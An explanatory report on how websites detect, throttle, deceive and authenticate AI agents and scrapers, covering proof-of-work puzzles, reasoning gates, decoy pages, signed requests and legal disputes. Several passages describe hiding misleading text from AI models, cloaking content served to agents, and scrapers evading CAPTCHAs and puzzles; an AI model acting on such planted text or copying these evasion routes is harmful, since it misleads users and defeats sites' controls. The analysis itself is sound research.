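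The distance depends on which signals the site records. Someone checking an essay has only the finished text, but a website can observe a visitor for longer or request more information. Extra signals never reduce the distance and often increase it, but collecting them also requires recording more about every human visitor.

Schnell points out that there is no single pattern of human writing, and the same is surely true of browsing. Someone who navigates by keyboard, for example, produces different signals from someone who uses a mouse. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of people on average may therefore flag a small group far more often. Schnell cites a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers of English. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated.

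### Why bulk scraping is easier to detect

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the formula but thought the conclusion too pessimistic, because a detector often has more than one sample to judge. For instance, someone who suspects that a Twitter account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts.

They showed that if d is above zero for one observation, the distance for a collection of independent observations approaches 1 as the collection grows. The number of observations needed grows roughly with 1/d², just as the number of CAPTCHA rounds did.

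For example, suppose a trait appears in 60% of agents' visits and 40% of people's, and nothing else distinguishes them. The distance is 0.2. A site that flags every visit with the trait catches 60% of agents but also flags 40% of people. If the site can link 100 independent visits to the same visitor, it can flag anyone who shows the trait at least 52 times, which catches about 96% of agents and flags about 1% of people.

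Sadasivan and colleagues replied that real samples are often neither independent nor plentiful. Sentences in the same document tend to resemble one another, and a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several more essays to check the first. Schnell explains that the two results are compatible, because one describes what happens as the sources become more similar and the other describes how much evidence can make up for that similarity.

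How much evidence a website can collect depends on what the agent is doing. A scraper that copies a shop's catalogue has to request thousands of pages, and each request adds evidence. The volume is also a signal, since no shopper opens 10,000 product pages in a night. A delegated agent that buys one pair of shoes gives the site one short session to observe and may never come back.

The scraper's disadvantage is smaller than the 100-visit example implies. Requests from one program repeat much of the same evidence, so a hundred of them give the site less information than a hundred independent observations would. The site also has to work out which requests come from the same scraper, and operators of evasive scrapers try to prevent that. A company that protects many sites has an advantage because it sees more of a scraper's traffic than any single site does.

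### How many blocks are mistakes?

Even a detector with a low false positive rate can make many mistakes if unwanted visits are rare. Suppose a site receives one million visits and blocks every one that its detector flags. The detector catches 90% of the unwanted visits and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | 5% of visits unwanted | 0.5% of visits unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted visits | 50,000 | 5,000 |
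| Correct blocks | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Legitimate visits | 950,000 | 995,000 |
| Wrong blocks | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 17% | 69% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. The second column has far fewer unwanted visits but about as many legitimate ones, so most of the visits the detector blocks there are legitimate ones it has misjudged.

The second column may better fit a shop that specifically wants to stop unwanted browser agents. Based on HUMAN Security's figure for 2025, browser agents probably made up well under 1% of all visits, and only some of them were unwanted. Their numbers have grown since.

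These results depend heavily on the false positive rate. At 0.01%, the upper limit that DataDome advertises, the site in the second column would wrongly block about 100 visits, or roughly 2% of all the visits it blocked. Laboratory studies are too small to confirm a rate that low. Wang and colleagues' best classifier made no mistakes on its test data, which included about 110 human sessions, but a classifier with a true false positive rate of nearly 3% could plausibly have done the same. The evidence is weaker still because each student contributed several sessions. At 3%, the site in the first column would wrongly block 28,500 visits.

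When a site is unsure whether a visitor is a person or an agent, it can slow the visitor down or require another check instead of refusing access. This reduces the harm to people wrongly flagged as agents.

### What a perfect detector would still miss

Detection can still identify simple scripts, bulk scraping and many AI agents that don't try to hide. Website owners can use it to measure how much of their traffic is automated, or to set different limits for different kinds of visitor. They run into problems when they refuse visitors because they were classified as automated.

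Even a perfect detector of automation would not separate welcome visitors from unwanted ones. In a hypothetical million visits to a shop, 100,000 are automated, and the owner would welcome half of those, such as search crawlers and agents sent by paying customers. If the shop blocks everything the detector flags, it turns away 50,000 welcome visits. It also admits every unwanted human visitor, including a rival's employee who copies the prices by hand.

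Recognising a particular agent, even by a signed identity, would help a site only a little, because one customer may use the agent to buy shoes and another to copy the whole catalogue. If sites start to treat AI agents better than other bots, the operators of ordinary scripts will also have a reason to disguise them as agents. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that scripts can already do this by using software designed for agents, so a site would have to tell real agents from disguised scripts.

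## Do added costs and decoy pages deter scrapers?

A site that can't reliably pick out scrapers can still try to make scraping unprofitable. A scraper's operator keeps fetching pages for as long as each one is worth more than it costs to get. If v is the value of one more page, c is the ordinary cost of fetching it and k is the cost that a defence adds, the operator stops when:

c + k > v

The site can raise the scraper's costs (k), for instance by making every visitor's machine do some work, or lower the value of what it collects (v) by serving pages that are useless to it. Ordinary visitors usually bear part of the burden, and they leave if the page isn't worth the wait. A good defence therefore burdens scrapers much more than ordinary visitors.

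### Paying for email with computing time

Proof of work began as a plan to stop junk mail, proposed by Dwork and Naor (1992) in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, taking perhaps ten seconds, and the recipient's computer would check the answer in a hundredth of a second. The total work had to grow roughly in proportion to the number of messages, so that bulk senders couldn't save effort by solving many puzzles together. Dwork and Naor wanted to restrain access without prohibiting it. Their design let approved bulk senders pay a fee instead, and people could accept mail from friends without any puzzle.

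Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would need to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to run and that spammers charged about 0.005 cents per message. Each machine therefore had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, and a 4.3-second puzzle would keep it below that number. But some advertisers could afford to pay twenty times as much. Making spam unprofitable at that price would require a 43-second puzzle, which limits each machine to 2,000 messages a day.

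The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, well below this limit. After allowing for the fast machines spammers would buy, Laurie and Clayton put the margin at a factor of eight. It fell to about four if spammers used a million hijacked computers, whose processing time cost them nothing. Some legitimate senders also sent far more than the average. The stricter limit, applied hour by hour to one day's records from a British internet provider, would have held up 13% of customers.

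Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring a puzzle for every email could not work, because the gap between honest and abusive use was too small. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

The gap is wider on the web, where a reader might need to solve one puzzle to use a site for a week, while a scraper may want a million pages from it.

### What a puzzle costs a scraper

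Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, revived proof of work in 2025. Iaso wrote it after Amazon's scraper overwhelmed a server that held Iaso's code. 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers* reported nearly 200,000 downloads and listed UNESCO and the software projects GNOME and FFmpeg among its users.

Anubis sends a new visitor's browser a string of characters. The browser has to find a number that can be combined with the string in a standard scrambling function to give a result beginning with a set number of zeros. The only known method is trial and error. At the default setting of four zeros, this takes about 65,000 attempts on average, while the server needs only one to check the answer. Each extra zero multiplies the work by 16. A browser that succeeds can use the site for a week by default.

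Suppose a scraper must solve a two-second puzzle for every page, and rented computing costs $0.04 per processor core per hour. A million pages then take about 556 core-hours and cost about $22. Two seconds is realistic, since *NGCaptcha* (2025), which proposes a test that starts with a similar puzzle, reports that browsers typically solve that puzzle in one to two seconds.

Anubis's default puzzle is much cheaper for a scraper to solve. In the 2025 blog post *Anubis*, Ormandy measured about two million attempts per second on one of Google's free cloud machines. The table combines that speed with the same price per core-hour, again on the assumption that every page requires a new puzzle.

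| Puzzle | Computing time per page | Cost per million pages |
|---|---|---|
| Anubis, four zeros | 0.03 seconds | $0.35 |
| Two-second puzzle | 2 seconds | $22 |
| Anubis, six zeros | 8 seconds | $89 |
| Laurie and Clayton's 43-second email puzzle | 43 seconds | $480 |

Even the cost in the last row is slightly below the $500 per million that cside reports for hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs. A two-second puzzle would stop only an operator who expects to make less than $22 from a million pages after other costs. Ormandy's own estimate was lower still, because he assumed that a scraper would solve one puzzle per site per week. He used the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a rough count of the sites using it, and found that six minutes of computing would be enough to solve a puzzle for each one.

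If a visitor's time is worth $10 an hour, a two-second wait for the same puzzle costs them about half a cent, or 250 times what the scraper pays for the computing. On an old phone that runs ten times slower, the wait is 20 seconds. The scraper's total bill is larger only because it solves many more puzzles. Ormandy, who had trouble reaching the Linux kernel's website without a desktop browser, objected that the puzzles burden people with little computing power, while AI companies have data centres.

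### Why the traffic fell anyway

In an interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Iaso recalled having thought that the proof of work provided security, but now believes that "any barrier to the website", rather than the computation itself, makes low-effort scrapers give up. Most of them cannot run JavaScript, the language of the scripts in web pages, so they never start the puzzle. Others run a full browser but don't save cookies, so they have to solve a new puzzle for every page.

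One site's figures fit this explanation. Ramblings of a Tampa engineer (2026) describes installing Anubis on an overloaded server. In about six hours, Anubis issued roughly 468,000 challenges, and visitors solved 1,479 of them, or 0.3%. The average delay for those who succeeded was 367 milliseconds. Anubis also refused about 52,000 requests outright and admitted about 101,000 without a challenge, most of them from Google's search crawler. The load on the server dropped sharply.

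Six hours is too short to show whether scrapers would come back with better software, and some of the unsolved challenges may have been abandoned by people. But the pass rate is almost the same as in Ullrich's trial of Turnstile, where about one request in 300 got through. If two different checks stop a similar share of traffic, the difficulty of the computation probably matters little.

The protection lasts only until enough operators upgrade their software. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux kernel's website, reported evidence that bots were solving puzzles with five zeros. At six zeros, the site became usable "only to extremely patient people". By the table's estimate, that setting would still cost a scraper less than $100 per million pages. The administrator therefore could not make the puzzles expensive for bots without making the site intolerably slow for people.

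In *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*, a post from September 2026, Iaso announced an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing. Specialised chips can make simple calculations extremely fast, but memory speeds vary much less between machines. Researchers proposed the same remedy for email, and Laurie and Clayton had already allowed for it. The best such puzzle still left a fourfold gap between the slowest and fastest machines. Iaso's puzzle would reduce the advantage of scrapers with special hardware, but it would not make an ordinary rented server expensive.

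Some users have moved to other defences. GNOME said Anubis had given "good results" on its code-hosting site, but decided to switch to more advanced bot management from Fastly, a network company that sponsors GNOME. Small sites without such a sponsor may still find Anubis worthwhile, because it is free and most of their unwanted visitors may be simple programs.

### Puzzles for language models

A hash puzzle uses processor time, which is cheap. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tried to make access more expensive for AI agents by using reasoning gates, which are word puzzles that take a language model many tokens to solve. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces, and its operator pays for each one.

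Each clue in the puzzle has a one-word answer, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. In one easy example, the clues lead to *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which give "isles". Harder puzzles have more clues from more fields. The site has a language model write the puzzles in advance and checks an answer just by comparing two words.

In the most favourable comparison, one model used about 4,900 tokens to write a puzzle and another used 46,000 to solve it, which Kumar and colleagues report as a ratio of 9.2. The average ratio was 6.4 for models that reason at length before answering and 5.2 for others. The researchers counted tokens instead of money because companies set token prices partly for commercial reasons. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may need fewer tokens.

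A ratio of nine is small for a public website. With Anubis's default puzzle, the visitor makes about 65,000 attempts for each one the server makes. A site with a reasoning gate also spends tokens on every puzzle it hands out, even if the visitor ignores it. If fewer than about one visitor in nine tries to solve the puzzle, the site spends more tokens than its visitors do. On the Tampa engineer's server, visitors solved only about one challenge in 300. A site could save money by reusing puzzles, but scrapers could then reuse the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that writing the puzzles costs more than they would like, and they expect large companies to supply them as a service.

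The gates are also harder for people than for agents. In a small trial, people passed in two of ten attempts without internet access and six of ten with it, and took about 11 minutes. Browser agents passed every time, in under five minutes on average. Kumar and colleagues consider the human failures useful because they make it impractical to hire people to solve the puzzles. They would let real visitors prove their identity in some other way, but a site that can already verify its human visitors has less need for a puzzle. Reasoning gates make more sense on services built for programs, where no person has to solve them. Agents that connected through such a service passed in 17 to 30 seconds.

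### Decoys reduce what a scraper gets

Decoy pages lower the average value of the pages a scraper fetches, because they cost as much to fetch as real pages but contain nothing its operator wants. If a share q of the fetched pages are decoys, the cost of each real page rises from c to c/(1 − q). Real pages therefore cost twice as much when half the fetched pages are decoys, and about 14 times as much when 93% are.

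The 93% figure in *WebMaze* (Zeng, Luo and Li, 2026) comes from tests on 12 web applications, in which three AI security scanners received no information about the defence. The decoys diverted scanners that search sites for security flaws, so the result may not carry over to scrapers that collect text.

According to Cloudflare, its own version, AI Labyrinth, adds hidden links to a site's pages when it detects unauthorised crawling, provided the site has switched the feature on. The links lead to a network of decoy pages that Cloudflare prepared in advance. People cannot see the links, and Cloudflare says it spares crawlers it has verified. The decoys carry an instruction that keeps them out of search engines.

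Cloudflare misleads scrapers rather than blocking them because a block alerts the operator. An operator who sees error messages knows the site has detected the scraper and can change its method until they stop. One who receives plausible pages may not notice the detection for some time. Decoys also help identify scrapers, because hardly any person would follow four links deep into irrelevant text. Cloudflare uses each such visit to train its detection system, which also protects its other customers.

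The argument is sound but incomplete, because Cloudflare's announcement doesn't give figures for how much scraping stopped or how long operators took to notice the decoys. The company admits that bots have learned to look for hidden links, which made older traps less effective, and says it plans to make its decoys harder to spot. Decoys can therefore delay scrapers' next adaptation but not prevent it. Since fetching a page costs very little, even a large increase in that cost may not exceed the value of the real pages.

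Li, Qiu and colleagues, in *WebCloak*, hide the real content inside the page. A web page's code is often too long for a language model, so scraping agents first simplify it. WebCloak scrambles the code to disrupt that step, and a script restores the page's normal appearance in a visitor's browser. WebCloak also adds invisible text that misleads the model. The researchers tested it on saved copies of 237 pages from 50 popular sites, containing 10,895 images. The share of images that leading AI scrapers retrieved fell from 88.7% to zero, and more than 90% of user-study participants noticed no harm to their browsing.

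The zero applies to the kind of opponent Li and colleagues assumed, a novice or intermediate user who wants cheap results and will not rebuild their tools. That reasonably describes many people who use AI to scrape, but a company that wants the images badly enough can pay for the engineering. Scrambling a page's code could also make the page harder for blind people to use, because the screen readers that read it aloud depend on the code's structure. A visual test would miss this problem.

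### Protecting the images themselves

Some artists alter their work before publishing it so that scraped copies are less useful for AI training. Two programs from the University of Chicago do this with changes that people can barely see. Glaze, released in 2023, causes a model trained on an artist's altered pictures to learn a different style. Nightshade, released in 2024, causes the model to associate pictures with the wrong things, which can damage it if enough altered pictures enter the training data.

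Later research found that this protection does not last. Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that simple, widely available methods defeated Glaze and similar programs. In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues showed that a program could detect Nightshade's changes almost every time and remove much of their effect.

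Artists are in a weaker position than websites, which can update their defences at any time, because they cannot change a picture that someone has already downloaded. Whoever has the copy can wait for a better method of removing the protection. Altering an image may still deter a company that collects pictures in bulk without cleaning them, but it offers little protection against someone who wants to imitate a particular artist.

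### Who else pays

Proof of work uses energy whether or not it deters anyone. Dwork and Naor already regretted that their puzzles did nothing useful, and Kumar and colleagues raise the same concern about reasoning gates, which make both sides run language models. Decoys waste energy on purpose, an objection that United Nations University notes about tarpits, which trap crawlers in generated pages. It adds that tarpits can also trap search crawlers and so make a site harder to find.

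Archives face a similar risk. Iaso had to exempt the Internet Archive, which preserves copies of web pages, from Anubis's checks. Iaso also advises site owners to admit Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, even though AI companies train on it, because companies that take pages from the collection don't request those pages from the site. Ordinary software faults can also block people. An early version of Anubis rejected some answers from phones with an odd number of processor cores, and Iaso did not own a device that had the problem.

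Decoys can also pollute the data that other people rely on. Cloudflare says it bases its decoy pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, but other defenders have no obligation to be as careful. Altered pages can also harm people directly when an AI agent acting for them reads one. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, compared language models' answers from the copy of a page served to a browser with their answers from the copy served to a declared AI agent. When the site had substituted different content, the share of pages with materially different answers was 31 to 60 percentage points higher than ordinary changes between visits would explain.

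So far, sites seem to refuse agents much more often than they deceive them. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under the names of eight AI agents and crawlers. Depending on the name, 18% to 28% of sites refused the request and 3% to 5% served altered content. Most of the alterations also appeared for an unknown bot, so they were probably not aimed at AI. Sites added text addressed to AI systems, which ordinary browsers did not receive, in only four cases. In one, a news publisher gave AI agents a bank's sponsored text. But the study would miss many decoys, because its programs announced themselves and sampled at most three pages per site, while products like AI Labyrinth target visitors that already look suspicious.

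Decoy pages could spread quickly because Cloudflare offers AI Labyrinth even on its free plan, and customers can turn it on with a single switch. Decoys also make mistakes harder to find than blocking does. Someone who is wrongly blocked sees an error and can complain to the site's owner, but an AI assistant that is wrongly given decoys may report them to its user as fact, and neither the user nor the owner has any reason to check.

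## Could signed identities and payment replace detection?

Personal AI agents often run on their makers' servers, so a shop may receive orders from thousands of customers through one company's computers. Even if the shop knows that a visitor is a program, it may be unable to recognise a regular customer, or to ban one fraudster without banning everyone who uses the same agent. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) addresses this problem.

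Cloudflare's main principle is that an agent should not change the relationship between a site and its user. Rijo (2026) explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the user would be as accountable as on a direct visit. The agent's operator would also be accountable, because an agent can do things that no user could. Under this principle, whether a visitor is a person matters less than who is responsible for the visitor and on what terms it may enter. Cloudflare has an interest in this argument because its customers are the websites that it says bear nearly all the burden of agents.

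Sites usually don't get enough information to tell who is responsible for an agent. Agents mostly identify themselves with a line of text that any program can copy, or by using known internet addresses, which cloud companies rent out to many customers.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for signing automated requests. It uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The agent's operator keeps one key secret and makes signatures with it, and anyone can check those signatures with the other, public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a procedure with four main steps:

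1. The operator puts its public key at a web address that it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, it signs a short statement that includes the site's name and an expiry time. It sends the signature together with the address of the public key.
3. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the key and checks the signature. It can keep the key for later requests.
4. The site applies its own policy. It might admit the agent, limit it to ten pages a minute, ask for payment or refuse it.

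The site and the operator need no earlier contact, so a new search engine doesn't have to arrange a password with every site it wants to index.

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key from that web address, so the common description of it as proof of who operates the agent is slightly too strong. If the key sits in the standard place on a well-known company's domain, the site knows that whoever controls the domain vouches for the key, but it learns almost nothing from a key on a domain that someone registered yesterday. Meunier and Major leave each site to judge whether the agent is harmless and whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests", so an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its address and start again under another.

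The signature also doesn't identify the agent's user. Lee's *The age of agents* explains why Cloudflare treats agents differently from the search crawlers it had long vetted. A crawler does what its owner wants, but an agent also takes instructions from individual users, so a trustworthy operator's agent may still be acting for an untrustworthy user.

The standard is unfinished. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it, and Meunier and Major's draft of 1 September 2026 is the group's first version. According to *web-bot-auth*, an explainer on a personal blog, the group had planned to submit its specifications for final review by 30 April. Companies have already begun signing requests, and some still use an older format. Under the September draft, sites may accept that format, but signers must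 not send it.

### What terms can a site set?

A site that knows whose agent is visiting can offer different terms to different operators. Many news publishers already try to do this in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0% of the reputable news sites in their sample refused at least one AI crawler there, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, and that the reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average. A crawler that obeys these files will therefore collect a worse selection of news than one that ignores them.

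Robots.txt was designed to refuse crawlers by name, regardless of how they use the pages. Content signals, which Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, add a line that permits or forbids particular uses, such as search or AI training, though compliance remains voluntary. Cloudflare said it would add them to the files it manages for 3.8 million domains, a figure that mostly reflects its default rather than decisions by individual site owners.

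Cloudflare can also enforce such a choice by blocking. Its *Your site, your rules* sorts AI traffic into search, agents and training, and says that site owners should expect search systems to send them readers or compensate them in some other way. For domains that join from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and agents on pages that show advertisements, but allows search crawlers. The default treats a person's shopping assistant like a training crawler, and the two are alike in that neither looks at the advertisements that fund the page.

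Sites can also charge for access. Under the paid-crawling scheme that Cloudflare launched in July 2025, a site answers a crawler's request with a price, and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. Signatures matter because the bill has to reach the right company. In August 2026 Cloudflare announced wallets for AI agents, which extend paid access from crawlers to any program and any kind of resource, as Manic (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that a group of publishers and technology companies launched in 2025, lets a site publish machine-readable licence terms, which can include a fee for each page crawled or each AI answer that uses the content.

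The best-known revenue figures come from private contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. At one cent a page, a publisher would have to sell two billion page requests to earn $20 million. The comparison is loose because the contract also covers the right to use the articles, but it suggests per-page fees will bring in little for most small sites.

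A site's defences also limit what it can charge. Suppose again that a page is worth v to a scraper's operator, costs c to fetch and costs a further k to obtain against the site's defences. The operator will pay a price p only if:

p < v − c and p < k

If hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs costs $500 per million pages, then k is about 0.05 cents per page. A price of one cent per page is 20 times as much, so an operator who cares only about cost won't pay it. For a large AI company, k also includes the risk of lawsuits, bad publicity and losing a contract, so it may pay much more. Payment can therefore replace detection for companies with a reputation to protect, but other operators have little reason to pay a site whose detection is weak.

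The chief executive of TollBit, a company that sells paid access for bots, told Digiday that blocking all bots encourages evasion. The claim serves TollBit's interests, but it is plausible. If a site detects and blocks bots without offering a way to pay, an operator who would have paid can only evade the block or give up.

### The disputes of autumn 2026

Personal agents became a consumer product that autumn, with Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and an agent called Instinct. All three are delegated agents, and websites soon blocked each of them. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, attributes the blocks to security concerns, deliberate bans and mistakes by systems that look for scrapers. A signature could help with the mistakes, but it does much less about security concerns and deliberate bans.

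Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from its shop on 20 September, after Meta had refused to withdraw it. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and places the block in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Amazon couldn't refuse Muse in robots.txt because Muse had no declared name, so it relied on its conditions of use, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026). A signature would have supplied the name, but Amazon already knew whose agent it was and didn't want it in the shop, so signing would mainly have made Muse easier to refuse.

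Amazon is also suing the AI company Perplexity over a similar agent. Yet Amazon has its own agent, Buy for Me, which buys products from other brands' websites, as InternetUA notes in *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Engadget's reporting.

Banks have a stronger security case, because a mistaken transfer is harder to put right than a mistaken grocery order. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October that the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. According to InternetUA, the bank's finance chief objected to agents that move money by using a customer's login and reading the screen, and warned that customers who share their logins may be liable for what the agent does.

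Charles Schwab, a brokerage, also blocks agents that log in as clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that a particular agent might try to log in 30 to 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). That is very few for a company with tens of millions of accounts, and Wurster takes it as a sign that clients aren't interested. However, the figure includes only the attempts that Schwab notices.

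Schwab does let AI systems connect through a channel it controls. Some clients trade this way, but the AI cannot move money out of an account. In May, Robinhood, another brokerage, began letting customers connect outside agents that can trade shares and make card purchases without approval for each transaction. The two firms' rules show that once an agent uses an approved route, a site can set separate permissions for reading a balance, trading and transferring money.

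The Verge reported on 17 October that the local business review site Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, and that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes the report. According to InternetUA, however, Delta told TechCrunch that it had no system for bookings by outside agents, but did not confirm that it was blocking any on purpose.

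Some blocks were accidental. Walmart, like Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, agreed to let Muse shop on its site, but its checks still interrupted the agent. Walmart said it had not designed them to stop Muse. Signatures suit this case well because Walmart and Muse's developer both want the agent to get in, and the site's software merely fails to recognise it.

Meta responded to the refusals by saying that a site that blocks an agent also turns away the customer using it (Neely, 2026, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*). That argument is more persuasive to a small shop than to Amazon, whose customers can easily visit the site themselves. Meta and several other companies have also started developing a common standard that would let authorised agents interact with sites, according to 24matins' *Les protections anti-bot deviennent le nouveau mur des agents IA* (2026).

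### Why unsigned visitors still need sorting

Signing is voluntary, and an operator will do it only if it gets its agent better treatment. The present incentives are mixed. Some of the sites that refused Chen and colleagues' programs may have noticed that they were using borrowed agent names, which signatures would prevent. Others probably refuse any visitor with such a name, so an honest agent gains nothing by proving its identity to them.

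Even if most welcome agents sign, the site still has to decide how to treat all other visitors. Suppose a hypothetical shop gets a million visits, with 900,000 from people, 50,000 from welcome agents and 50,000 from unwanted programs. Its detector flags 90% of programs and 1% of people, and the shop blocks every flagged visit. In the second column of the table, 80% of the welcome agents sign and the shop admits them without further checks.

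| | No agents sign | 80% of welcome agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome agents blocked | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| People blocked | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Unwanted programs blocked | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Share of blocks that are wrong | 55% | 29% |

Signing helps the agents a lot, but the shop still wrongly blocks the 9,000 people. The unwanted programs don't sign, so the shop must still tell them apart from its human visitors, and it is no better at that than before.

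The shop could do without detection by refusing every unsigned visitor, but this would also turn away people, because their browsers don't sign requests either. Meunier and Major warn that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated or evading anything. The magazine publisher People Inc. adopted a milder version of this policy, according to Search Engine Journal. It switched from a list of programs to block to a list of programs to admit, and the number of program names it blocked rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000. This blocks programs that give an unfamiliar name, but a program that claims to be an ordinary browser would presumably still have to be detected some other way.

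Requiring a login doesn't fully replace detection. An agent that logs in to a Schwab account with the client's password looks like the client, so Schwab still has to detect it.

### Could people prove that they are people?

A site could safely refuse unsigned programs if its human visitors could prove they were human. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to do this in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials, then puts a credential on that person's phone. When a site asks, the phone proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and gives the site a pseudonym that works only there. The pseudonym lets the site recognize a returning credential and limit each person to one account. Two sites cannot match their records, and the issuer doesn't learn where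 anyone uses the credential.

The credential proves that a person holds it, but not that a person is at the keyboard, because the holder can lend it to an agent or sell it. Adler and colleagues accept this. Limiting each person to one credential still makes it hard for someone to pose as a thousand people, and a holder could use the credential to show that an agent acts for a real person.

Device attestation is a weaker proof that is already in use. A phone's hardware is used to prove that the phone is genuine, and the site receives a token that doesn't identify the device. Apple has offered this since 2022 so that iPhone users can skip some CAPTCHAs. Google proposed a related system for web browsers in 2023 but dropped it that November, after Mozilla and other critics objected that sites could use it to shut out unapproved browsers and operating systems. Attestation also doesn't rule out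 agents, since a genuine phone may be running one.

The main privacy objection to personhood credentials is that someone has to check who people are. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does this by scanning irises, and in March 2024 Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data there. Supporters reply that good cryptography separates this check from what the person does afterwards. But cryptography can't limit how often sites ask for the proof. If asking takes very little effort or expense, a site may require a credential to read an article as well as to open an account.

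Credentials could also exclude people who have no identity papers or smartphone, or who don't trust their government. Allowing several issuers would help, since someone rejected by one could go to another. But each added issuer would also let a person collect another credential, so with five issuers, one person could open five accounts where the limit was meant to be one.

Identifying agents can also expose people. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identification means for the people agents act for. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to one person, because sites could use it to track that person. But a site that wants to ban one abusive customer needs a way to single them out. Cloudflare now offers a Hashed User ID, a scrambled label for the account behind a shared agent. If an agent's operator gave every site the same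 label for a user, the sites could combine their records, so a separate label for each site would be safer. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) go further and propose letting sites admit bots and limit their rate without tying a request to a particular sender.

### Who decides which signatures count?

The best argument for an open standard is that anyone can use it without permission. Any operator can publish a key, and any site can check it. A student's research crawler can identify itself the same way Google's does, without paying for its own block of internet addresses.

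A signature is useful only if the site trusts the name behind it, and a shop owner can't assess thousands of unfamiliar names. Admitting every signed agent wouldn't work either, because a scraper can sign under a new name each week. Most owners will therefore rely on a list that someone else maintains. Cloudflare has one, which operators apply to join through a form in its dashboard. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, a post on an advocacy blog, supports the signatures but objects to the list. According to the post, agents must meet Cloudflare's policy and a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes them if their traffic drops off. A new agent could then be kept off the list because it lacks the traffic that being listed would bring.

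Cloudflare can fairly answer that a listing is useful only because agents are vetted, and that site owners may still admit agents that are not listed. The open standard also reduces the power of any single list, because an operator that Cloudflare rejects can use the same key with sites that rely on another list. That protection is limited while so much of the web uses Cloudflare.

The standards for identifying an agent's user are at an earlier stage, and the companies writing them have much at stake. Cloudflare has announced a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to take its proposals to standards bodies, but Rijo notes that it has not named the members. Meta, which is working on the other standard, also makes one of the agents that sites are refusing.

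## What may a site or an agent lawfully do?

The United States has no law specifically for AI agents that visit websites. Judges instead apply older laws on trespass, hacking, contracts and copyright, and the outcome often depends on whether the visitor logged in and whose computer sent the request.

### Public pages, logins and terms of service

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered an auction-comparison site to stop crawling eBay's auction pages, which anyone could open. The crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. As Pattison and colleagues explain, the court treated the crawling as trespass to chattels, an old legal claim for interfering with someone else's property. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court made that claim harder to bring. It ruled that a man who sent mass emails to Intel's staff had not trespassed,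 because he neither damaged nor impaired the company's servers. A site that relies on trespass therefore needs evidence of harm, and an agent that buys one pair of shoes causes hardly any.

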